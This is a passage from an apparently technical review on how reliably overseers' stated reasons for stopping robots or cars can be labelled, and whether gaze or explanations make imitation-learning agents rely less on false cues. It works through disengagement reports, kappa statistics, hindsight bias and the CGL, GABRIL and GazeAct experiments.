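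The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash grouped these explanations into patterns, such as leaving a view once the robot had finished handling an object. Participants corrected or approved the patterns. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, then used the patterns to suggest explanations for five more shifts, and participants could accept, edit or delete its suggestions. Llama worked from text that listed the robots' activities and the objects in view, and was not given the video.

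Participants rated their personal summaries an average of 5.92 out of 7 for being "reflective and helpful", and some said they had discovered habits they hadn't known about. But several doubted their own explanations. Two said that knowing how a clip ended made it hard to separate memory from later justification. Another could not tell whether the tool had helped them remember or, in their words, "makes me fake remember".

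Zhou and colleagues report that the ratings of confidence and memory helped people avoid claiming too much. The study did not check whether confident explanations were more accurate. They may not be, since people in the choice-blindness experiments described the wrong face as confidently as the right one. An engineer could reasonably discard explanations with low ratings, but high ratings don't prove that an explanation is accurate.

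Another risk is that someone who no longer remembers a gaze shift may accept a plausible suggested label and come to believe it. Zhou and colleagues recognise this risk but did not measure how accurate the suggestions were. One participant would prefer the suggestions to manual work only if they were right 80% or 90% of the time, and found that checking them took less time but more mental effort.

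Zhou and colleagues call the explanations they collected "participant-endorsed rationales" and are careful not to treat them as established causes. A future version of the study could borrow a control from choice blindness experiments by including a few gaze shifts that the person never made. If people explained those just as readily, their explanations of the real ones would deserve less trust.

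### Removing the named cue

A stated reason implies a prediction. If an overseer stopped a robot because of a horn, then they should be much less likely to stop it in the same scene without the horn. Engineers can test this in a replay or simulation by measuring

effect of the cue = P(stop | cue present) − P(stop | cue removed).

Nisbett and Wilson ran an early version of this test with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a baby drowns. Some of their 152 students read it without a description of the baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it increased the passage's emotional impact. But removing it changed the average rating of that impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale.

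As an example of the test, with invented numbers, suppose an overseer says they stopped a warehouse robot because they heard a forklift's horn. They could also see the blue warning light that the forklift projects onto the floor. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator in four versions, with both cues, only the horn, only the light, or neither. The overseer supervises 40 runs of each version, in random order and mixed with unrelated scenes. At 15 seconds per run, the 160 test runs take 40 minutes.

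The table shows the number of stops in 40 runs under three possible explanations:

| Version | Only the horn matters | Only the light matters | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn and light | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Light only | 3 | 37 | 36 |
| Horn only | 38 | 3 | 36 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, removing the horn cuts the stop rate from 95% to 7.5%, which strongly supports the overseer's account. In the second, removing it barely changes the rate, so the overseer has probably named the wrong cue.

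The third case shows why engineers should remove the rival cue as well. The horn is enough to make the overseer stop when there is no light, yet taking it away lowers the stop rate by only five percentage points, with a standard error of about six, so the horn looks irrelevant on that comparison alone. Newell and Shanks describe a similar problem with doctors who treat weight and blood pressure as interchangeable signs because the two usually go together. If there are many possible cues, engineers could vary them all at once across more runs and estimate how much each one affects the decision, as Morris and colleagues did with homes and films.

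Asking overseers for their reasons before the test can also affect the results, because an overseer who has just said "I stopped for the horn" may stop for horns in the simulator to be consistent. Engineers could run the test some days later without explaining its purpose, or include similar scenes in routine training before asking anyone for reasons. They should also use new scenes with the same cues, because an overseer who recognises the original clip may stop the robot from memory.

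Some cues are hard to remove. Editing the video won't remove a warning the overseer remembers, but engineers can give the warning to some overseers and not others. If the stated reason is that the robot failed to slow down, engineers can instead make the robot slow down and see whether the overseer lets it continue.

Even a clear result shows only what the overseer tends to do, which may not be what caused the original stop. Someone who reliably stops for horns may have stopped that time because of the light. The simulator also lacks real danger, so people may wait longer to intervene. The test is therefore best suited to reasons overseers give often, where a wrong label would affect many training examples.

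## How reliable are causes labelled afterwards?

Testing a stated reason in a simulator takes too long to do for every intervention, so more often someone assigns each one a cause afterwards. Researchers call this retrospective annotation. The annotator can be the overseer working from memory, a colleague using the overseer's notes, an outsider watching video, or a language model working from any written account.

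Which causes can be labelled depends on who does the labelling. Overseers can report causes that the recording missed, such as a horn, but may forget them within a week. Outside annotators can work from the video months later, though they can label only what it captured. For *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (2018), outside annotators watched recordings of real driving and labelled the causes of drivers' actions, such as a stopped car ahead. Two people labelled each session independently, a third merged their labels, and an in-house expert reviewed the result. The labels therefore record what several viewers thought caused each action, which may differ from what the driver reacted to.

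### California's disengagement reports

The largest public collection of such labels comes from California, which from 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, or switches out of autonomous mode. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies had to state who initiated each disengagement, what kind of road it happened on, and what caused it, in language a non-technical person could follow.

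Many of the descriptions explained very little. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) gives examples from the reports for 2014 to 2020. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready", Waymo wrote "Disengage for a software discrepancy", and Uber wrote "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". A reader of Uber's entry learns that a driver chose to step in, but not what cue prompted the decision.

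*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed 14,778 disengagement reports from 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation. Each distinct description appeared in 27 reports on average. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements and described them using prompts that their companies supplied, so what looks like free text was often closer to a choice from a list. The prompts varied widely between companies and changed between the two years.

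California set no standard list of causes, so each research team made its own. Zhang, Yang and Zhou used nine categories, while Khan and colleagues used seven, divided into 38 narrower ones. In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) used an algorithm to group similar descriptions, then named the groups by hand. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) also had to invent categories. It notes that some disengagements in companies' crash reports were missing from their disengagement reports.

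These choices affect the results. Zhang, Yang and Zhou removed descriptions of fewer than five words and the reports from Apple and Uber, which repeated the same information many times. That was sensible, but the 14,282 reports they kept over-represent companies that gave fuller explanations. In Khan and colleagues' analysis, the share of disengagements due to planning fell from 30% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the share due to wrong predictions about other road users rose from 19% to 30%. The cars may have changed between those years, but the prompts and the mix of companies also changed.

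The analysis by Khan and colleagues also has no category for emergency vehicles, because none of the descriptions clearly mentioned one. At least one test driver in those two years probably took over after hearing a siren, but there is no way to tell from the reports.

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that replaced disengagement reports with reports of hard braking, immobilised vehicles, and takeovers in response to a system failure. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies no longer have to report precautionary takeovers. For each hard-braking event, they must give the type of object that the car perceived as the trigger (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), which records the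 car's cue rather than a person's.

### What people say when asked later

Drivers give reasons that the California categories leave out. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users by video call and asked whether and why they switched off the car's driver assistance. People mentioned erratic steering and running red lights, which a log might show. They also mentioned three reasons that a camera facing the road would not capture: being in a hurry, having an uncomfortable passenger, and feeling embarrassed in front of other drivers by the car's behaviour.

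The interviews are useful for listing possible causes, but we can't use them to label the cause of any particular takeover, because the question was about people's habits. One researcher did all the coding, so we don't know whether someone else would have sorted the answers the same way. Nordhoff and De Winter report only reasons that came up at least five times, which is reasonable for a summary but would leave out rare causes.

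Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked for reasons much sooner. Their 27 participants supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and could intervene once in each tunnel by giving it a new destination. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. The run then stopped, and participants explained why they had intervened.

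The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others and pointed to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or getting stuck near a wall. The five experienced operators gave the robot more time and talked about inefficient navigation. One admitted that with more patience they might have seen the robot correct itself. Part of this difference may come from timing, since people who waited longer had seen more of the robot's behaviour before explaining themselves. Jiang and colleagues also illustrate the reasons with quotations but don't count them, so it isn't clear how consistent the pattern was.

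Still, outside annotators may misread why an expert intervened. A novice labelling an expert's stop may well write "stuck near a wall" when the expert had watched the robot waste time for a minute and the wall was incidental. Comparing their confidence ratings wouldn't show which account was right. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators at 6.8, although the novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored.

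### Agreement beyond chance

A common check on labels is to have two people label the same events separately and compare. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

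Suppose two annotators each label 140 of 200 stops "visible object" and the other 60 "something else":

| | B: visible object | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: visible object | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| A: something else | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 160 stops, or 80%. By chance, they would both choose "visible object" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "something else" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, for a total of 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

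Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if one label dominates. Suppose each annotator labels 10 of the 200 stops "something else", but only two of those stops are the same. They agree on 184 stops, or 92%, but kappa is only 0.16. This low value is informative for hidden cues, because the rare label is the one that matters and the annotators hardly ever agree on it, though some researchers regard kappa's sensitivity to a dominant label as a flaw.

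Published kappas for the causes of disengagements seem to be rare, but there are some for related judgements. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators with identical instructions read through 56 actions by a software agent fixing a bug and marked where someone should have interrupted it. Pairwise kappas were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, and no action was marked by all three. One annotator had to start again after marking 53 of the 56. The exact figures mean little because they come from a single recording, but they suggest that people may disagree about whether a stop was needed, even before they consider the reason for it.

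In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators sorted 120 interventions into types such as "factual correction" and "data provision". Their kappa was 0.23, excluding items that either annotator had marked "none". *Why2Speak* sensibly concludes that an automatic classifier can't be more reliable than the categories it uses.

### When both annotators are wrong

Even a perfect kappa wouldn't show that the labels are correct. Imagine that two annotators watch silent video of the 100 stops in the warehouse example, which the overseer made because of a forklift horn. The yellow sign is in view at 80 of them. Both annotators label those 80 "sign" and the other 20 "no visible reason". They agree on every stop, so kappa is 1, but both give the wrong cause for 80 stops.

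A third annotator with the same video would probably make the same mistake. To measure accuracy, engineers need evidence that the annotators didn't have, such as the overseer's own note or a microphone recording. If collecting this for every stop costs too much, they could collect it for a random sample.

The same limit applies to language models. Khan and colleagues used Gemini Pro to sort the 2023 reports into their seven categories, giving it labelled examples from 2022. It matched the researchers' labels for about 95% of all reports, but for only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions. The higher figure overstates the model's performance because it counts a correct label again each time a company repeated a stock phrase. Both figures measure agreement with the researchers, who had inferred the causes from the same few words. For example, if a driver wrote "planning issue" after stopping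 for a siren, the model and the researchers would agree on the wrong cause.

### Knowing how it ended

People who label events afterwards usually know what happened next, and this changes what they think was important. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who were told the British had won gave it 57%. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the passage people considered relevant, and they were largely unaware of this.

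That last effect is the most worrying for cause labels. If a pedestrian walks into view two seconds after an overseer stops a robot, an annotator may see the pedestrian as the obvious reason, even if the overseer had reacted to a noise. Some participants in the Attune study noticed a similar effect on their own explanations.

Engineers can't discard the frames after an intervention, because a hidden cue such as an approaching forklift may come into view only then. A reasonable compromise is to label each intervention twice. The annotator first watches the video up to the intervention and records a cause, which the software locks. They then watch the rest and record a second answer. If the two differ, engineers know that the label depends on what happened later and can look for other evidence.

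Existing studies partly address this problem. Jiang and colleagues ended each run at the intervention, so participants explained it without seeing whether it had worked. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people with a background in automotive engineering judged whether automatic emergency braking had been justified. They saw the software's classification only after answering, so it could not influence their answers. But their replays began when the brakes activated and ran for at least five seconds, so they saw what followed. The replays also showed the traffic from above, without the driver's view.

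### Making room for an unexpected cause

Category lists make labels easier to count but can force an odd event into the wrong category. The California DMV's new *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has nine numbered causes, including software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. Companies can enter more than one, but none of them is "unknown". If a driver took over from a failing car after hearing an ambulance, the company might choose "actions of other road users" or "other emergencies". Either choice would be defensible, but the label wouldn't show that the car couldn't detect the siren.

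Free text avoids this only if people write their own descriptions. California's old reports had an open field for the cause, and companies filled it with stock phrases. A note in the overseer's own words, recorded just after the stop, would probably work better. An annotator can choose a category later and keep the note attached so that others can check the choice.

The list should include both "other" and "unknown". "Other" is for a cause that the annotator can identify but the list lacks, and "unknown" is for a stop that the annotator can't explain. Several similar causes under "other" are a reason to add a category. Schwager and colleagues used "unknown" for drivers whose intentions were unclear. Annotators need such options. In *Why2Speak*, one of the two annotators chose "none" for seven of the 120 items. The automatic classifier had no such option, so it had to give every item a type.

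Keeping each annotator's label instead of merging them also helps, since disagreement can be a sign that the cause wasn't visible. Engineers can then ask the overseer about the disputed and unexplained stops while there is still some chance of a useful answer. In the warehouse, the 20 stops labelled "no visible reason" would be the best clue that the sign wasn't the reason for the other 80.

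## Do trained agents rely less on the wrong features?

A correct record of the cue is useful for training only if it changes what the agent relies on. A better score does not prove that this has happened, because gaze may help a network find something small, such as the ball in the game Breakout, without making it less likely to use a false cue. To separate these effects, researchers plant a false cue in the training data and measure how much it harms agents trained with and without the human record.

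### The confounded-screen test

In the standard test, de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen in Pong. Players often hold the same action for several frames, so a network can do well in training by copying the printed action. When the network plays alone, the screen shows its own last action, and copying that just prolongs whatever it was doing.

Researchers train one agent on normal screens and another on screens with the printed action, known as confounded screens. They then compare the game scores:

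share of score lost = 1 − (score on confounded screens / score on normal screens).

An agent that ignores the printed action should lose almost nothing.

Saran and colleagues ran this test on CGL, their loss function that penalises a network for missing places where the player looked. They trained agents on 15 minutes of play for each of 20 games. Scores fell by an average of 47.8% with behaviour cloning alone and 34.0% with CGL added.

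Most of that difference comes from a few games. CGL lost a smaller share of its score than plain behaviour cloning in 11 games and a larger share in eight, and in Montezuma's Revenge both fell to zero. In Enduro, CGL's score rose by 98%, but only from 4.2 points to 8.3, whereas behaviour cloning reached 386 with more data. In Hero, behaviour cloning fell from 13,255 points to 110, while CGL fell from 19,023 to 10,038. In Berzerk, behaviour cloning lost 69% and CGL lost 12%.

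Without those three games, both methods lose an average of 42%, so these results give little reason to expect that CGL would help in a new game. Leaving out a method's three best results is harsh, though, and the gap in Hero is much too large to come from luck in individual games.

Saran and colleagues also report that CGL outscored behaviour cloning by an average of 571% on confounded screens. Most of this average, too, comes from Hero, where the gain was 9,051%. The average gain across the other games was 100%.

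### GABRIL and the retest of CGL

Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the test with GABRIL, which also discourages activity where the player did not look. They recorded 1,160 minutes of play across 15 games, trained eight networks for each method and game, and evaluated each network 100 times. They compared GABRIL with CGL and several other methods. The table gives each method's average gain over behaviour cloning on the same kind of screen:

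| Method | How it uses gaze | Normal screens | Confounded screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Adds a gaze map to the input | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Masks a second copy of the image | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Contrastive | Compares copies of the image with different parts blurred | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| CGL | Penalises missing what the player looked at | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GRIL | Predicts the gaze point along with the action | 5.2% | 12.8% |
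| GMD | Drops fewer signals where the player looked | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | Matches the network's activity to gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | Both of the above | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| OREO | None (hides random objects) | 13.0% | 11.3% |

GABRIL's average gain over behaviour cloning roughly doubled on confounded screens. When a method's gain in a game is larger on confounded screens, the method lost a smaller share of its score there than behaviour cloning did. Calculated from the individual game scores, the average loss was 30% for behaviour cloning and 22% for GABRIL, which lost the smaller share in 13 of the 15 games.

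OREO is a useful comparison because it uses no human data. It matched GABRIL on normal screens, but its advantage shrank slightly on confounded ones. This suggests that gaze helped the network rely less on the false cue, beyond improving the network in general.

However, an agent that loses 22% of its score still relies on the printed action to some extent. In Demon Attack, GABRIL lost 61%, almost as much as behaviour cloning (64%).

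GABRIL also worked reasonably well in two games when only 20% of the data included gaze. This would matter to engineers who already have a large log and could record gaze only for new interventions.

### Why the two CGL results differ

In the retest, CGL gained only 0.8% over behaviour cloning on confounded screens, and both lost about 30% of their scores. The choice of games does not explain why CGL had a much larger advantage in the original study. On the 11 games that both studies used, CGL originally lost 28% and behaviour cloning lost 47%. In the retest, CGL lost 31% and behaviour cloning lost 28%.

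The recordings are a more likely explanation. Saran and colleagues used the Atari-HEAD dataset, in which the game waited for the player at every frame, so players had time to look at everything that mattered before moving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues made new recordings, in which the game ran at 10 to 20 frames per second. They did this because behaviour cloning had done poorly on the older recordings, possibly because the people had played badly. Those poor results left more room for improvement.

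The amount of data probably matters less. On normal screens, CGL improved on behaviour cloning by an average of 95% with 15 minutes of play per game and 86% with 300 minutes. But Saran and colleagues ran the confounded test only with 15 minutes of play per game.

Luck in training may also have played a part. Saran and colleagues averaged 30 episodes per game, apparently all from one trained network, whereas the retest averaged results from eight networks. Two networks trained on the same data can behave quite differently, so one good training run in Hero or Berzerk could have moved the original average a lot.

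Finally, each team's own method did best among the gaze methods it compared. On normal screens with 15 minutes of data, Saran and colleagues found that CGL improved on behaviour cloning by 95%, while AGIL improved on it by 10%. In the retest, AGIL did slightly better than CGL. Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, but researchers usually know their own method best. The retest deserves more weight because it involved many more training runs, though GABRIL's results would also be more convincing if a separate team reproduced them.

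### A false cue that is easy to mask

The confounded screen is a fairly easy test for gaze, because the printed action appears where a player has no reason to look. Almost any mask that darkens that part of the screen should help, including one that keeps the centre brighter than the edges. Neither study tried a centre-weighted mask on confounded screens.

A false cue beside the true one, such as the yellow sign at a blind corner in the warehouse, would be harder to remove. It would fall inside the gaze mask, so GABRIL would encourage the network to use it.

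The test also measures reliance only indirectly. A network might lose points because it copies the printed action, or because the print distracts it in some other way. Researchers could check by changing the printed action while keeping the rest of the screen the same, and measuring

reliance = P(agent moves left | screen shows "left") − P(agent moves left | screen shows "right").

A value near zero would show that the agent ignores the print, whatever its score. Neither study reports this measurement.

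### Driving with gaze

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested GABRIL in a driving simulator. They chose ten tasks that seemed likely to produce causal confusion and recorded 71 minutes of driving. GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting, more than any other method they tried. But they trained only one network per method, and they planted no false cue, so the improvement may have come from better driving in general.

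Gong and colleagues later compared methods on the same recordings, with icons showing the car's previous action added as a false cue. Their own method, AutoFocus-IL, uses a vision-language model's choice of objects instead of gaze. The gaze method GRIL came close to it on familiar routes, but AutoFocus-IL scored much higher on new ones.

### Robot arms in standard and altered scenes

In GazeAct, Pani and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model with and without gaze on 18 real tasks, such as opening a rice cooker. For each task they ran 50 trials in the standard scene and 50 in altered scenes, where they moved objects, changed the appearance of things nearby, or added unfamiliar objects. Gaze raised the overall success rate from 48.1% to 58.6% and improved it on every task.

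| Scene | Without gaze | With gaze | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 points |
| Altered | 40.3% | 50.3% | 10.0 points |

This is good evidence that gaze helps robots complete tasks, but weak evidence that it reduces spurious attribution. Altering the scene lowered the success rate by about 16 percentage points with or without gaze. As a share of the original success rate, the loss was slightly smaller with gaze (25% compared with 28%). If gaze helped mainly by stopping the robot from relying on irrelevant features, it should have helped more when those features changed. The altered scenes also mixed several kinds of change, and moving a cup changes the task even for a robot that relies on all the right features.

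Pani and colleagues also checked whether the gaze had to come from the operator. On six of the tasks, they replaced it with other attention targets:

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Computed saliency | 67.2% |
| Operator's recorded gaze | 73.5% |

Computed saliency gave a little over half the benefit of real gaze. It came from a network designed to predict where people look in first-person video, so it is better described as an estimate of human gaze than as an alternative to it. Recording this particular operator's gaze added the remaining 6.3 points. For everyday tasks, much of the value of gaze therefore seems to come from knowing where most people would look. That knowledge would be less useful for explaining an unusual intervention.

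Saran and colleagues compared gaze with an even simpler substitute, a map of what had just moved on the screen. They used a version of imitation learning in which the agent is shown the game but not the player's actions. With 300 minutes of data, gaze improved scores by an average of 344% and motion by 213%, but gaze's lead comes almost entirely from the game Centipede. Without Centipede, the averages are 101% for gaze and 108% for motion.

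Weighting gaze too heavily lowered success in Pani and colleagues' tests. A weight of 0.001 produced the 73.5% above, but success fell to 58.0% at 0.01, slightly below training without gaze, and to 38.0% at 10. An engineer who picked the wrong weight could easily conclude that gaze doesn't work.

Prabhakar and colleagues present a different kind of evidence that gaze makes agents rely less on the wrong features. Their agent plays Atari games using written rules about objects, and gaze raised its average score in Asterix from 2,519 to 6,308. Without gaze, the agent played Asterix worse when trained on more data. The researchers think it was fitting coincidences in the recordings, and that gaze helped it ignore them.

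That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by planting a false cue, and they also suspect a mismatch between their hand-written rules and how the person played. In the same experiments, two neural networks that used gaze scored lower than ordinary behaviour cloning in Asterix and Freeway but higher in Seaquest.

### The Toyota device study

People controlling a robot may not look where they would when doing the task by hand. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, most of whom work at Toyota, tested this in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025). Their 16 participants picked up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest.

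Eight participants, who could see the scene directly, each did the task in four ways:

- with their own hands
- with a robot gripper held in the hand
- with the control arm of a two-part robot system, using the gripper on that arm directly
- with the full system, in which a second arm some distance away copied the control arm's movements

The other eight always used their own hands, but in some trials they wore a headset that showed either their own view or a robot's view from above. Everyone completed eight trials per condition.

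For each trial, the researchers measured the average distance in the image from the gaze point to the relevant object, and from the gaze point to the hand or gripper. The object was the fork or spoon during picking, and the cup or knife rest during placing. Their score for each person is the share of trials in which gaze was closer to the object:

score = (1/N) · Σ [ distance(gaze, object) < distance(gaze, gripper) ],

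where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not.

The remote arm drew people's eyes towards its gripper, probably because people can feel where their own hand is but have to watch a distant gripper. During picking, scores were significantly lower with the remote arm than with any of the other three methods. During placing, they were lower than with bare hands or the control arm alone. Scores were also lower with the view from above than with the participant's own view through the headset.

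Telling participants to look at the objects raised the scores, so instructions can partly counter the effect, but participants in the headset experiment also found the task more demanding with these instructions. The score is less informative during placing, when the gripper holds the fork and looking at either counts as looking at the gripper.

Ishida and colleagues then tested how these differences affected training. They always used demonstrations from the remote arm and varied only the source of the gaze data, all of which came from trials without the extra instructions. For each source, they trained a network to predict gaze and applied it to the demonstrations. They left each image clear around the predicted gaze point and blended fractal patterns into the rest, which should teach the robot to ignore everything else.

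The table shows the robot's success rate over 16 trials of each kind. In the last two columns, the researchers had added distracting objects.

| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, with distractors | Place, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Own hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Control arm alone | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
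| Remote arm | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

With gaze from people using their own hands, the robot succeeded in 28 of 32 trials without distractors and 24 of 32 with them. Without gaze, distractors reduced its successes from 22 to 9. This is better evidence than GazeAct's that gaze can make a robot less sensitive to irrelevant things, although the distractors were new objects rather than a false cue planted in training.

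Training with gaze from the remote arm worked much worse than training without gaze. The robot succeeded in only 3 of 32 trials, and adding distractors made no difference. This is a real example of a problem Banayeeanzade and colleagues noted in theory, in which an agent is robust to irrelevant features but bad at its task.

Ishida and colleagues suggest that looking at the gripper adds little, because the robot already has the gripper's position, and that gaze spread over several things may be harder to predict. Each figure comes from 16 trials of a single task, so the exact ranking of the devices is uncertain, but a fall from 7 successful picks in 16 to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

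Pani and colleagues' operators also controlled their robot remotely, yet their gaze helped. Pani and colleagues used gaze to add a small penalty to the training loss, whereas Ishida and colleagues used it to scramble most of the image. If the operator looks at the wrong thing, a small penalty does limited damage, but scrambling can hide the object the robot needs. This fits Pani and colleagues' finding that the penalty did harm at high weights.

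An overseer's gaze might have the same problem. Someone checking whether a robot has a firm grip has good reason to watch the gripper, even when the cue that makes them intervene is somewhere else.

### Explanations that name the right feature

Words can name a feature directly. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) tested this with false cues that matched the true one perfectly in training. An agent had to choose the odd one out from a set of objects. During training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three was enough to identify it. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features, such as shape.

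The researchers then changed the objects so that each feature singled out a different one. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature. More than 85% of the time, agents trained with explanations chose by the feature they had learned to explain, although the training rewards had never favoured it.

Those agents learned by trial and error. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found the same effect in agents that learned only from recorded data, a setup closer to imitation learning. Agents trained on explanations about shape, for example, tended to choose the object with the unusual shape.

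Training on explanations can also make an agent rely more on the wrong feature. In the first experiment, colour, shape and texture were equally useful during training, and the agents followed whichever one the explanations mentioned. If an overseer sincerely but wrongly says they stopped a robot because of a sign, a system trained this way may rely on the sign more than it would have without the explanation.

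Naming the right feature does not always help either. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) used an artificial task in which a model compared how often two numbers appeared in a list. An indicator showed which pair of numbers to compare, and the other pair served as the false cue. Relevant explanations, given as extra input, helped the model find the right feature when they contained full information, but not when they identified only the causal feature.

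These shorter explanations failed even when the true and false cues were uncorrelated, so the model seems to have had trouble using the explanations at all, rather than being misled by the false cue. Similarly, an agent may not connect the word "horn" with anything in its data unless it is trained to.

### Marking the right part of an image

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) tested marked features on image classification. In one task, a network had to tell simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads. The explanation was a small box around the tip of the triangle or the curve of the circle. The false cue was a square in the top left corner of every fox image and the top right corner of every cat image. They also planted similar squares in images of triangles pointing up or down, and coloured squares in photographs of two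 bird species.

They trained networks on these images and tested them on clean ones. Networks trained with the boxes were the most accurate on all three datasets and at every training set size. The squares never covered the marked features but could appear right beside them, so this was in some ways a harder test than the confounded Atari screen.

In a separate test without planted squares, they checked whether the networks had learned the intended rule by giving them new images to which the same rule applied. For example, they removed the bodies from the foxes and cats, leaving only triangles and circles. The table shows average accuracy over 30 networks, where guessing would give 50%:

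| Training images | New test images | Labels only | Older penalty method | Boxes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 10 triangles | Pentagons | 56.1% | 56.5% | 71.0% |
| 100 triangles | Pentagons | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The boxes helped most when there were few training images. With 1,000 images, a network could learn much of the rule from the labels alone.

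The older method, which penalizes the network for relying on unmarked parts of the image, did little better than training on labels alone, and sometimes did worse. Tao and Shokri think the penalty can conflict with the ordinary loss. Their method avoids this by alternating between training on the labels and training on the marked features. CGL, GABRIL and GazeAct all combine the two objectives in a single loss, so the same conflict may help explain why they are so sensitive to the weight on gaze.

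Interventions are rare, so engineers may have explanations for only a small part of the log. Tao and Shokri tested a similar case, in which one class made up a tenth of the images and only that class had boxes. Stops make up the same share of approaches in the warehouse example. With 100 images of foxes and cats, accuracy on the triangles and circles was 57.3% with labels alone, 64.2% with boxes on the rare class, and 65.7% with boxes on every image. With 1,000 images, the boxes made no real difference. Explaining only the stops may give much of the benefit when the log is small. With triangles and pentagons, however, boxes on the rare class alone helped much less than boxes on every image.

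Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to use only the marked features. They also knew the true rule and drew the boxes to match it, so the experiment shows what correct explanations can do but doesn't test explanations from overseers.

Marked features can help real robots too. Besides the carrot task, Gong and colleagues trained an arm to pull a pot, using objects that a vision-language model had marked. Without distracting objects in the background, behaviour cloning succeeded in two of ten attempts and AutoFocus-IL in eight. With them, behaviour cloning never succeeded and AutoFocus-IL succeeded six times. No person did the marking, so an overseer's explanation is probably worth collecting mainly when a model would guess wrongly.

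### Overseers and errors over time

In all of these tests, the true cue was in the data the agent received. The enemy was on the Atari screen, the pedestrian was in the driver's view, and the fox's head was in the picture. None of the tests used a cue that was missing from the agent's data, like the forklift horn.

The gaze also came almost entirely from people who were doing the task themselves. The exception was Pani and colleagues' test with people who watched a simulated robot. Training on this gaze raised the robot's success rate from 57.9% to 69.6% and helped with all ten arrangements of the objects, which suggests that a watcher's gaze can be useful. But these people watched demonstrations and did not have to decide when to stop the robot. An overseer's gaze in the seconds before a takeover may be less orderly, and those seconds would make up only a small part of the recording.

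Errors over time are another gap, since GABRIL does not address the copycat problem, in which an agent learns to repeat its last action.

Intervention logs are especially prone to this problem because takeovers last for many steps. Suppose a log has 10,000 steps, including 20 takeovers of 50 steps each. A learner could predict whether the overseer is in control by assuming that nothing has changed since the previous step. It would be wrong only at the start and end of each takeover, or 40 times in total, so it would be 99.6% accurate even though it would never begin an intervention if used on its own.

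Gaze is poorly suited to fixing this. An agent that receives several recent frames can often infer its last action from how things are moving, even without a printed action. If a robot arm is swinging to the left, the swing reveals the previous command. The overseer is probably watching the arm, so a gaze mask would highlight the movement that the agent should not copy.

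## What a recorded cue can do when the agent cannot sense it

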